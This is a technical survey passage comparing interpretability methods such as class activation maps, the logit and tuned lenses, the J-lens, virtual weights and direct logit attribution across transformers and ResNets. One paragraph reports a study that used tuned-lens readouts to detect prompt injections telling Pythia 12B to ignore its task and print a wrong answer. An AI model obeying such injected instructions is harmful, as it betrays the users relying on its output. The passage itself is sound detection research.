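Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, call M_c a class activation map. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) has the same network produce these maps during its forward pass by turning the classifier into a 1×1 convolution and moving it ahead of the averaging, without changing the logits.

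ResNet-50's classifier can be applied to all 49 positions of the last feature map, but to the outputs of only three of the 16 blocks. Its readouts at individual positions have an advantage over the patch readouts of a vision transformer (ViT) with a class token, because the 49 scores for a class average exactly to the network's logit for that class, while the ViT's final patch vectors are not used to compute its output.

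Zhou and colleagues used the maps to locate objects with networks trained only on image-level labels. In three earlier convolutional classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, they replaced the layers near the end with a new convolution, average pooling and a linear classifier. To find an object, they kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Their best network had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on ImageNet's test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes but well above the 26.7% of a GoogLeNet trained with boxes.

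A finer last map seemed to improve localisation. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7×7 map, had a top-5 localisation error of 49.34% on the validation images. The modified version, with a 14×14 map, had an error of 43.00%, even though it classified images slightly less accurately. The new convolution may account for some of the improvement, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the original network's weakness to its coarse map. Downsampling between stages reduces the computation needed for the last map, but it also limits how precisely the map's scores can locate an object.

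The score at one position can also depend on parts of the image that aren't beneath it. In ResNet-50, the receptive field of each position in the last map is wider than the whole image, so a high score for "dog" in one corner may come partly from a dog in the middle. The map therefore gives only the approximate location of the evidence in the image, even though it shows exactly how each position contributes to the logit.

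## Decoding intermediate states through a learned map

The logit lens can fail because earlier layers use the state's components differently from the last layer. Applying a learned map to the state before the output head can correct some of this mismatch. Belrose and colleagues trained such a map for every layer of several language models and called the method the tuned lens.

### How the tuned lens works

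The tuned lens adds one step to the logit lens:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U · LN(A_l h_l + b_l)

The only new parameters are the matrix A_l and the vector b_l, which form the translator for layer l. The translator converts the state into the coordinates that the head uses. Training changes only the translator.

The vector b_l accounts for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A_l accounts for directions whose role changes with depth. If layer 5 represents "a plural noun comes next" along one direction and the last layer represents it along another, A_l can map the first direction to the second.

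At each position in a text, the network gives a distribution p over the next token and the lens gives a distribution q. Training reduces the average KL divergence D(p ‖ q), so the target is the network's own prediction rather than the actual next token. Suppose the text continues with "billion" but the network predicts "million". Training on the text would reward a translator for finding "billion" in an early state, even though the network never predicts it. Belrose and colleagues avoided this so that training would not push the translator to learn more than the network had. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

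One reason for a correction is that the state often grows with depth. In the largest GPT-2, the length of the state vector increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Layer normalisation may be responsible. Each layer receives only a normalised copy of the state, which lacks the scale needed to cancel earlier content exactly, but the layer can overshadow that content by adding a larger vector. In some other language models, the state shrinks with depth.

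Where the state does grow this much, most of the late state comes from later layers, even if they erase nothing. The head's layer normalisation stretches an early state to the usual length but can't add what the later layers would contribute. Multiplying the state by a constant wouldn't help, because the normalisation removes the constant. The translator's effect depends on the length of A_l h_l relative to b_l. If A_l h_l is much shorter than b_l, the lens gives nearly the same distribution for every text, which is a sensible fallback when the state holds little information about the next token.

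### What the correction achieves

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1/20. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its average output was much closer to the network's. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had largely failed, though for GPT-Neo they passed the translated state through the network's last layer before the head.

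The readouts also predicted how late in training the network settled on its answer to a question, which played no part in the translators' training. The researchers defined a question's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. In Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between prediction depth and how late the network settled on its answer was positive on all eleven tasks with the tuned lens, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

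Another test used the readouts to detect prompt injections that told Pythia 12B to ignore its task and print a wrong answer. The researchers fitted a detector to the layer-by-layer readouts of normal prompts and measured how well it separated normal prompts from injected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the tuned lens, the detector scored at or near 1 on five of nine tasks. On one of these, it scored 1.00, compared with 0.68 with the logit lens. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle layer's state was without decoding it, did about as well or better on eight of the nine tasks.

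Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the network rely on the same parts of the state. They searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output, then fixed the state's component along each direction at its average value, first for the lens and then for the network. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the effects on the lens and on the network was 0.89, and every direction that affected the lens's output also affected the network's.

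But a lens can lower perplexity without finding more information. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trained a tuned lens on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b_l, without which the two lenses gave almost the same readouts. Since b_l is the same for every text, it improved these early readouts only by shifting them toward typical tokens.

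### What equal width contributes

In GPT-2 small, A_l is a 768×768 matrix with 589,824 weights. It can be this small because the number of positions and the width both stay constant across layers. The vector for the tenth token in layer 3 corresponds to the vector for the tenth token in layer 12, so the same matrix can be applied at every position. A general linear map between two full-context states would have about 6×10¹¹ weights.

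Reusing the network's head also saves weights. If every layer of GPT-2 small had its own new unembedding, each would have 38.6 million weights. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took considerably longer than reusing the head and often gave worse perplexity.

Because A_l is square, it can start as the identity matrix, with b_l at zero. The untrained tuned lens is then exactly the logit lens, and training changes it only where doing so brings the readout closer to the network's output.

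The identity is also a useful baseline for trained translators. Ignoring normalisation, the direction in the state that most raises a token's logit is u in the logit lens and A_lᵀu in the tuned lens, where u is the token's row of the unembedding. Both vectors have as many components as the state, so their cosine shows how far the translator has turned the token's direction. Gurnee and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.9 in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is further evidence that A_l did very little there.

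Because layers have equal width, a translator trained on one layer can also be used on another. Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting increase in loss, which they called the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were low overall and lowest between nearby layers. They were higher between layers with less similar covariance matrices, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. They were also higher when a translator trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions was used on a layer without them than in the opposite direction.

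This is better evidence of shared coordinates than CKA, because rotating one layer's states would ruin the readouts of a translator trained on another layer but would not change CKA. The evidence is weaker for early layers if their translators' output comes mostly from b_l, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a translator that hardly uses the state would transfer well even if the layers had different coordinates.

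Translators trained on one network can also be used on another. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B, a base model, and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On one dataset, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte of text higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On another, the difference was not significant.

### A translator for ResNet-50

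A translator from the first stage of ResNet-50 would have to turn a 56×56×256 map into the 7×7×2048 map that the head takes as input. A general linear map between them would have 802,816 × 100,352 weights, or about 8×10¹⁰, roughly 3,000 times as many as the whole network. Applying one matrix at every position, as in a transformer, would not work on its own because the 3,136 input positions don't correspond one-to-one with the 49 output positions. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how to shrink the grid.

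| Translator from the first stage to the last | Weights | Spatial information it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| General linear map | 80.6 billion | No restriction chosen in advance |
| Average over the whole map, then a 2,048×256 matrix | 0.52 million | None, only each channel's average |
| Average over each 8×8 square, then the same matrix at 49 positions | 0.52 million | Which square a value came from |
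| 1×1 convolution with a stride of 8 | 0.52 million | The contents of one position in 64 |
| 8×8 convolution with a stride of 8 | 33.6 million | Which square, and some of the arrangement inside it |

The choice affects how to interpret a bad readout. Suppose two images activate the same edge channels equally often, but the edges form a circle in one and are scattered in the other. A translator that averages over the whole map gives both the same logits, although the network's later 3×3 convolutions can tell them apart. If the readout fails to identify a wheel, the first stage may not represent the wheel, or the averaging may have discarded the arrangement that represents it.

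The 33.6 million weights of the 8×8 convolution may not help much with this. The head averages the convolution's 49 outputs, and because every step is linear, the result depends only on 64 averages per channel, one for each position within the 8×8 square. Objects in photographs don't line up with an 8×8 grid, so these averages will usually be similar, and the logits will depend mostly on each channel's overall average.

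Adding a ReLU to the end of the translator would make the arrangement matter more. The ReLU would be reasonable because ResNet-50's real final state also comes from one, but it would make the translator nonlinear.

Because the width changes between stages, the translators also differ in size. After averaging, a translator needs 0.52 million weights for the first stage, 1.05 million for the second, 2.1 million for the third and 4.2 million for the fourth. Only the fourth-stage matrix is square, so it is the only one that can be initialised to the identity. For the first stage, the nearest substitute for the identity is W₃W₂W₁, the product of the matrices on the three remaining projection shortcuts, ignoring the ReLUs and batch normalisation.

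A translator for one block could still be used on other blocks in the same stage, but a translator for the first stage can't be applied to a state from the second. In ResNet-50, the transfer test on Pythia 12B would become four separate tests, one per stage, and none of them would compare states from different stages.

### Probes, early exits and stitching

Alain and Bengio trained probes on the intermediate states of convolutional image classifiers in 2016, well before the tuned lens. The states do not need to have equal width, because a probe's weights can fit a state of any size. For the first stage of ResNet-50, after averaging over spatial positions, the weights would form a 1,000×256 matrix.

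An accurate probe shows that a simple classifier can recover information about the label, but not that the network uses this information. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers at Apple asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream could also recover the colours and materials of background objects, which were irrelevant to the answer. Much of the information about the picture could still be recovered from the tuned lens's readouts for the top two answers across the layers. Training a readout to match the network's output therefore doesn't remove all irrelevant information from it.

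Probes and translators are more alike in ResNet-50 than in GPT-2. GPT-2 small's unembedding turns 768 components into 50,257 logits, so every readout through it lies in the same 768-dimensional part of the space of possible logits. A new unembedding could choose a different part. ResNet-50's classifier, W_c, turns 2,048 components into only 1,000 logits. If its 1,000 rows are linearly independent, then for any 1,000×256 matrix P there is a translator A for which

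W_c A = P

so a linear translator followed by the frozen head can compute anything that a new linear probe can. What separates the two is the training target. On an image of a wolf that the network labels as a husky, a probe should learn to give "wolf", and a translator "husky".

Early-exit classifiers let a network stop partway through on easy inputs to save computation. The network uses the information that an exit reads, because the exit's answer becomes the network's answer. But Belrose and colleagues point out that procedures such as CALM, a 2022 method for language models, change how the network trains, so researchers can't use them to analyse an existing network. A successful early exit shows what middle layers can learn to represent when trained to support early exits, which may be more than they represent in an ordinary network.

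Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another by training only a layer between them. According to Belrose and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) was enough to join independently trained networks with little loss of performance. The tuned lens stitches a middle layer directly to the unembedding.

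A stitch shows more than a probe does, because the upper network's own layers have to process the translated state. If they process it successfully, the state contains the information they require, and a linear map can put it in a form they can use. The stitching layer may still rely on a direction that the lower network itself does not use.

The projection shortcut in a ResNet is close to a ready-made stitch between two stages. When Veit and colleagues deleted the residual branch of a block at a stage boundary, only this shortcut joined the stages. A map of the same shape, trained without the branch, should do at least as well as the shortcut on the training images, and would show how much of the next stage's input a linear map can provide.

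### The average Jacobian

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, also maps an intermediate state into the coordinates of a late one, but the map comes from derivatives instead of training. The Jacobian ∂h_final/∂h_l is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each component of h_l on each component of the final state. The J-lens uses its average,

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

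where t is the position of the change, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E averages over positions and 1,000 passages of text. The readout is softmax(W_U · LN(J_l h_l)).

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity. An identity shortcut passes changes through unaltered, so a single layer's Jacobian is I + ∂F/∂h, where F is the layer's residual branch. The product over several layers is the identity plus terms from the branches. Fewer of these terms remain near the end of the network, and the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

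The tuned lens and the J-lens both use a square matrix for each layer, but their readouts differ considerably. On a question whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on every set, and the tuned lens did worst of the three lenses tested. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the network's next token, and the J-lens was the worst. Training a translator to match the output evidently makes it good at predicting the output but hides the intermediate steps.

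On questions that needed several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the network's output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's or the logit lens's direction. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.89 in Pythia 410M, because the directions most important to the tuned lens can also be important to the network without carrying an intermediate step.

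The logit lens is more useful for interventions than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly decoding tools, with little use for interventions. *MicroLens* reports experiments that edited states in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer language model from Google. Pushing the last token's state along the logit lens's direction for a chosen word made the model output that word for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens's direction reached this rate only at layers 22 to 30. The J-lens did better when the edit replaced one country with another at the country's own token. The model then gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the logit lens at the same layer.

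Even a J-lens readout doesn't prove that the network uses the information on a particular text. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", *MicroLens* found that "Texas" was readable both at the city's name and at the answer position. Replacing the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the same information at the answer position. The averaging is also a limitation, because J_l keeps only the effects that a direction has consistently. In early layers, the J-lens worked less well on words with many meanings.

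A Jacobian can be rectangular, so the J-lens could in principle cross a stage boundary. This is an inference from the formula, since Gurnee and colleagues worked with language models. Adding the same small vector v at all 3,136 positions of a first-stage map in ResNet-50 changes the average of the last map by approximately Jv, where J is a 2,048×256 matrix. If J is averaged over many images and x̄ is the average of the first-stage map, W_c J x̄ gives a score for each class.

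J contains W₃W₂W₁ where a transformer's Jacobian contains the identity, again ignoring the ReLUs and batch normalisation. J also includes the effects of the branches, so it accounts for the computation that each projection was trained alongside. But adding v at every position ignores spatial arrangement, just as averaging over the map does. An edge may raise the score for "cat" in one image and lower it in another, depending on the edges around it, so the average effect could be close to zero even if the network relies heavily on edges.

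## Tracing what one layer writes and another reads

The logit and tuned lenses decode the whole state, which is the sum of everything the layers have written so far. They don't show which layer wrote a particular part of the state, or which later layers respond to that part. In a transformer, the weights alone show some of this.

### Virtual weights

An MLP in a transformer writes to the residual stream through a matrix W_out, and a later MLP reads from the stream through a matrix W_in. If the earlier layer's neurons have activations a, that layer adds W_out a to the stream. The later layer multiplies the whole stream by W_in, so, leaving normalisation aside, the input to its neurons includes the term

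W_in W_out a

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product W_in W_out virtual weights. Each one is the strength of the direct connection between an early neuron and a later one, however many layers lie between them.

Suppose a stream has three components. An early neuron writes along (2, 0, 1) and a later neuron reads along (1, 3, −1), so the virtual weight between them is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. When the early neuron has an activation of 4, it adds (8, 0, 4) to the stream and raises the later neuron's input by 4. Another early neuron writes along (0, 1, 3). Its virtual weight is 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, so it has no direct effect on the later neuron, even though its write vector and the later neuron's read vector are both nonzero in the second and third components. Rotating the stream changes all these vectors but none of the virtual weights, because the rotation in W_out and its inverse in W_in cancel.

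An attention head has three reading matrices, for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier layer can influence where the head attends as well as what it copies. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues used products of this kind to find second-layer heads that use the output of first-layer heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Its keys must therefore contain information about the preceding token, which a first-layer head supplies by copying from each position to the next. The connection between that head's output and the induction heads' keys stood out from the others, and it remained after the researchers corrected a bug they later found in the calculation. The corrected version also showed that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

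The unembedding matrix W_U also reads from the stream, so putting it in place of W_in gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. Likewise, multiplying it by the embedding matrix W_E gives each input token's direct effect on the logit of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues say this product, W_U W_E, often captures common word pairs, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

Direct logit attribution applies this to a particular text. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the logits as a sum with one term per layer, which, with the normalisation's learned gains folded into W_U, is

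logits = Σ s W_U z_i

where z_i is the contribution of the embedding or of one attention or MLP layer, and s is the factor by which the final normalisation scales the state. In the example, let the unembedding row for "cat" be (1, 1, 0) and the row for "dog" be (0, 2, 1). The first neuron's contribution of (8, 0, 4) adds 8s to the logit for "cat" and 4s to the logit for "dog". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens that looks at individual heads and neurons. The lens decodes the running sum, and direct attribution decodes its terms one at a time.

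### Pairs of layers with and without a projection between them

GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers, 12 attention and 12 MLP. They form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs of an earlier and a later sublayer, and both sublayers in every pair use the same 768 coordinates.

Virtual weights can also be defined within a stage of ResNet-50 if one ignores the ReLUs. Each block's branch begins and ends with a 1×1 convolution, so the same matrix product connects two blocks at every position. In the first stage, the earlier block's W_out is 256×64 and the later block's W_in is 64×256, so the product W_in W_out is a 64×64 matrix that connects channels inside one branch to channels inside the other.

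Between a block in the first stage and a later block in the second, the state passes through a projection. If P is the projection's matrix, the connection is

W_in P W_out

with sizes 128×512, 512×256 and 256×64. The product exists even though the stages have different widths, but it depends on a third learned matrix. Suppose the early neuron writes (2, 0, 1) into a three-channel stage, and P turns this into (0, 2, 1, 1) in a four-channel stage. A later neuron that reads along (1, 3, −1, 0) then has a virtual weight of 0 + 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. Padding the early vector with a zero and ignoring P would give 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. The connection also exists only at positions that the shortcut's stride keeps, one in four for each boundary in the original design.

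The branch of a new stage's first block reads the old state before the projection acts, so it shares coordinates with every block of the previous stage. ResNet-50's 16 blocks form 120 pairs. Of these, 40 need no projection, because 27 lie within a stage and 13 join a block to the first block of the next stage.

| Projections between the write and the read | Pairs of sublayers in GPT-2 small | Pairs of blocks in ResNet-50 |
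|---|---|---|
| None | 276 | 40 |
| One | 0 | 48 |
| Two | 0 | 26 |
| Three | 0 | 6 |

Similarly, the output head shares coordinates with all 24 sublayers in GPT-2 small but with only the last three blocks in ResNet-50.

If the projections were the only obstacle, connections could still be traced across ResNet-50, because a computer can easily multiply by a few extra matrices. The results would be less direct, though, because retraining one projection would change every connection that crosses it. The nonlinear operations between a write and a read are a more serious obstacle.

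### Normalisation

Batch normalisation doesn't complicate this, because after training it is a fixed scaling and shift. In ResNet-50 it directly follows each convolution, so we can multiply W_in, W_out and P each by their own scaling, which leaves a constant to add.

Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that changes with every token. Elhage and colleagues fold its other steps into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as one variable factor. This factor scales every contribution to a token's state equally, so their relative sizes stay the same. Paths that go through different layers are harder to compare because they are scaled by different factors.

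Direct logit attribution fixes the factor s at its value from the forward pass. But s depends on the whole state, so removing a contribution would change it. Suppose the final state is (3, 4) and normalisation scales it to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). For a token whose unembedding row is (1, 1), the logit is 1.4. If one layer contributed (1.5, 2), half of the state, direct attribution credits it with half of the logit, or 0.7. Without that layer's contribution, the state would be (1.5, 2), which also scales to (0.6, 0.8), so the logit would still be 1.4.

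In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct attribution with the true direct effect for each attention head in GPT-2 small. They found the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. However, they looked only at the logit of the correct token. The prediction depends on the differences between logits, where the error may be smaller because any error shared by all logits cancels out.

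The researchers then removed the normalisation by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. With the variable factor gone, the error in direct attribution fell to exactly zero. The loss of the largest GPT-2 rose by only about 0.03 on text similar to the training data. The modified models were also overconfident.

Part of the overconfidence may come from three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. They have large output weights, so in the original model they can change the predictions by adding a large vector to the stream, which changes s. Direct attribution would rate them as unimportant because they affect all the logits about equally. Fixing any of them at its average raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without normalisation.

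A gradient can correct some of this error. *READ* (2026), which studies video classifiers, takes the derivative of the logit through the final normalisation, so a contribution that only lengthens the state gets no credit. This correction removes between 32% and 44% of the direction that plain attribution uses. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, but the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block moved it by 97%, so *READ* averages the gradient over each block's whole change. In language models, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ignores the normalisation's derivative when scoring attention heads, and uses a tuned lens to address a bias that affects heads in early layers.

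### ReLUs

A ReLU on the stream interferes more with adding up the layers' contributions, because it acts on each channel separately. Suppose a channel in ResNet-50 holds 4. The next block adds −6, the ReLU turns the resulting −2 into 0, and a later block adds 5. The channel ends at 5, whereas a transformer's stream would hold 3, the sum of the three contributions.

For a single image, a researcher can make the contributions sum to each channel's final value by recording which channels each ReLU set to zero and counting everything added to them before that point as zero. The first two contributions then count as 0 and the last as 5. But if the block that added −6 had added nothing, and the later block had still added 5, the channel would have ended at 9 instead of 5. The block therefore lowered the final value by 4, although this method assigns it no effect.

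Layer normalisation has a similar problem, since fixing s also gives an exact sum but sometimes the wrong effect. However, layer normalisation has one variable factor per token, whereas the last map of ResNet-50 alone has 100,352 values that a ReLU can pass or block. The errors may still be small in practice, because the sums in the 164-layer network that He and colleagues monitored were mostly above zero. Repeating the GPT-2 test on ResNet-50, by removing one block's contribution at a time, would measure the errors.

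Pre-activation networks keep an exact sum on the shortcut, but every block and the output head read that sum through a ReLU, so their response to one contribution depends on the others. In both kinds of ResNet, the logits can't be split exactly into one fixed linear term per block.

CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with captions. Earlier researchers had divided the output of its vision transformers into contributions from each layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, could not do the same for CLIP's ResNets because a ReLU follows every addition. They therefore analysed only what happens after the last block.

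### Is the residual stream linear?

Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects to the usual account of transformers as well. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he accepts that the state is a sum but denies that this makes it linear in a useful sense. Write the state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = e + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_ℓ

where e is the embedding and each c is one layer's contribution. The state is certainly linear in these terms, since it is their sum. Now suppose that a researcher adds a vector v after layer q, as people do when they steer a language model towards a topic. One might hope that the later state simply changes by v, or by some simple function of v. Instead it becomes

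h′_ℓ = e + c_1 + … + c_q + v + c′_{q+1} + … + c′_ℓ

where the contributions after layer q are new. Those layers respond to the altered state through nonlinear MLPs and normalisation, and their attention heads also bring in information from other positions.

A later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote, even though each layer only adds to the stream. Suppose the stream has one component and the next layer computes F(x) = −ReLU(x). A state of 1 becomes 1 − 1 = 0. If a researcher first adds 3, the state entering the layer is 4, and it becomes 4 − 4 = 0, so the intervention doesn't change the result. Something similar may happen in real transformers. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and they suspect that these neurons remove old information from the stream.

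Hewitt also argues that residual connections have nothing to do with this kind of linearity, because a plain network's state is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others. The algebra is right, but the sum is more informative for a transformer because it splits the state into contributions from many layers. For a plain network, it only restates that the state is the latest layer's output.

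He also disputes the claim that layers read and write linearly. He argues that an MLP starts with a matrix multiplication, but this does not make the whole MLP linear. In his formula for writing, the MLP normalises its output before adding it to the stream, so even the neurons' activations do not contribute linearly. That formula does not describe GPT-2, which normalises only what a layer reads. In GPT-2, doubling a neuron's activation exactly doubles what it adds to the stream, though the activation itself still depends nonlinearly on everything earlier.

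Hewitt concludes that the architecture gives no advance reason to trust the logit lens. Knowing that a middle layer's state shows the network's eventual output would require a linear relation between the middle layers and the last, which doesn't exist. The architecture gives no advance reason to trust steering vectors either. He grants that adding vectors to the stream often works surprisingly well, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond predictably to such additions, but researchers should still judge each method by its results.

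Baroni and colleagues' results support his emphasis on the later layers. They removed layer normalisation from models and tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a state in one prompt with the corresponding state from another. Many researchers had blamed layer normalisation for the method's errors, but removing it made the estimates no more accurate on average, so other nonlinear operations are probably responsible.

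The exact accounting of a single forward pass still holds despite the objection, because once the network has run, every contribution is a known vector and their sum is the final state. Virtual weights also remain valid as a description of direct connections, though not of a layer's total effect. Claims that go further depend on experiments. For instance, the sum alone gives no reason to trust intermediate readouts, but Belrose and colleagues provided one when they deleted single layers of Pythia and found that most deletions hardly changed the predictions.

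### Interference weights

Another weakness of virtual weights is that training cannot set them all independently, so some are bound to be by-products of others. This would be true even in a network with no normalisation and perfectly linear reads. GPT-2 small's MLPs have about 57 million weights in their reading and writing matrices, but the 66 pairs of MLPs together have about 623 million virtual weights, all computed from those matrices.

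Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this happens in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation, so every direct path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 learned features, which are usually easier to interpret, and wrote out all the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

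One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still performs adequately because other paths outweigh this one. Attention and the MLP also give their highest scores to wrong tokens, but "E" scores fairly high on every path.

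Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". But large weights weren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the byte sequences that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful.

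Two large weights can also cancel. One feature responded to new lines in computer code, and it depended on the current token and on code elsewhere in the context. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it was tracking position, but a second path, through attention, carried position information with almost exactly the opposite effect. The sum of the two was nearly constant.

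Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, but that still leaves a large number. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, which would mean more than 150 million in a one-layer model. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, but even that share would be some eight million weights, more than the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would give a shorter description, and they warn that repeating their measurements on large models would take a lot of computation.

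Parts of ResNet-50 may have less of this problem. A single MLP in GPT-2 small writes from 3,072 neurons into 768 components. The three blocks in ResNet-50's first stage write from 64 channels each into 256, so in principle each block could have a separate part of the state. The third stage is more crowded because its six blocks write from 256 channels each into 1,024. These counts don't show how training uses the available room, and a single channel can still respond to several unrelated things.

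### Following single channels

The ReLU that prevents additive attribution in ResNets also makes their channels a privileged basis, so studying the channels one at a time is reasonable. Single dimensions of a transformer's residual stream are usually poor units of study, although Elhage and colleagues found that some stand out, probably because of the Adam optimiser.

Bu and Gandelsman used this at the end of CLIP's ResNets, where attention replaces the usual averaging over positions. For a given image, the output is exactly a sum over channels, attention heads and positions. They found that each channel-head pair contributes along nearly a single direction. When they replaced every pair's contribution with its projection on one direction, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole channels reduced it to 66.9%. One channel responded to butterflies in general, and its pairing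 with one head responded to butterflies on clothing. The pairs were not perfectly specific, and the method cannot show how earlier blocks produced the butterfly channel.

Longon followed channels through ResNet-18. Inside a block, channel 80 of the shortcut and channel 80 of the branch add up to channel 80 of the output, so comparing the three shows what the block does to that channel. The projections between stages mix the channels, so a channel can be traced back only to the start of its stage.

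Longon's 2025 study used such comparisons to find channels that respond to the same pattern at two sizes. For a channel to qualify, the branch had to respond more strongly to the shortcut's preferred image when Longon enlarged the central half of that image to full size. The output's responses to the two preferred images also had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

| Block of ResNet-18 | Channels | Candidates for scale invariance |
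|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (second block of the first stage) | 64 | 6 (about 9%) |
| 2.0 (first block of the second stage) | 128 | 2 (about 1.5%) |
| 2.1 (second block of the second stage) | 128 | 23 (about 18%) |
| 3.1 (second block of the third stage) | 256 | 46 (about 18%) |

The other three blocks in the study had none. Longon suggested in 2024 that the last stage may have little room for a larger version of the same pattern, because each value there depends on nearly the whole image. That doesn't explain why the first block of the third stage also had none.

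The candidates look plausible. The photographs that most activated the shortcut never overlapped with those that most activated the branch, but the output's top photographs often included some of each. This would happen if the sum responds to both sizes, but also if the channel combined two unrelated patterns. Longon's 2024 study added a third condition, that shrinking the branch's image should activate the shortcut more, and still warned of false positives.

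Longon compared removing the candidates with removing each of ten random sets of other channels from the same block. Removing the candidates reduced accuracy on enlarged images slightly more, which is Longon's evidence that they matter for recognition. The difference, measured relative to the damage on normal images, appeared in both block 2.1 and block 3.1 at every enlargement.

The way Longon chose the random sets weakens the comparison. To keep the candidates from looking important merely because they were useful in general, Longon required that removing a random set from block 2.1 do more damage on normal images than removing the candidates. (Such sets were rare in block 3.1, where a slightly looser rule applied.) But channels chosen because removing them hurts on normal images may matter less on other images because of how they were chosen, and that alone could produce a small difference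 in the direction Longon found.

The studies also describe what the channels respond to without tracing the weights that produce the response. If a shortcut and a branch detect the same pattern at two sizes, the connections that build the two detectors should match, apart from their scale. Longon proposes checking this and training a ResNet-18 without shortcuts to see whether it is less robust to changes in size.

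## Architectures that separate constant width from attention

GPT-2 combines attention with constant width, while ResNet-50 combines convolutions with stages of different widths. Testing the logit lens on networks that combine these features differently can show whether it fails on ResNet-50 because of the convolutions or the stages.

### Convolutions at constant width

ConvMixer, which Trockman and Kolter introduced in 2022, cuts an image into patches, as ViT does, and then applies convolutions to a grid whose size and number of channels never change. ConvNeXt normally has four stages, but it also has an "isotropic" version without them. The base-size isotropic model has 18 blocks and keeps a 14×14 grid of 768 channels throughout. It classified 82.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 81.8% for a ViT of about the same size.

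Earlier board-game networks had constant width. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plays chess with a convolutional network that keeps one position for each of the 64 squares and 256 channels through all 19 residual blocks. Early versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, copied this design. Shrinking the grid would save little computation on such a small board, and the network has to score moves from particular squares.

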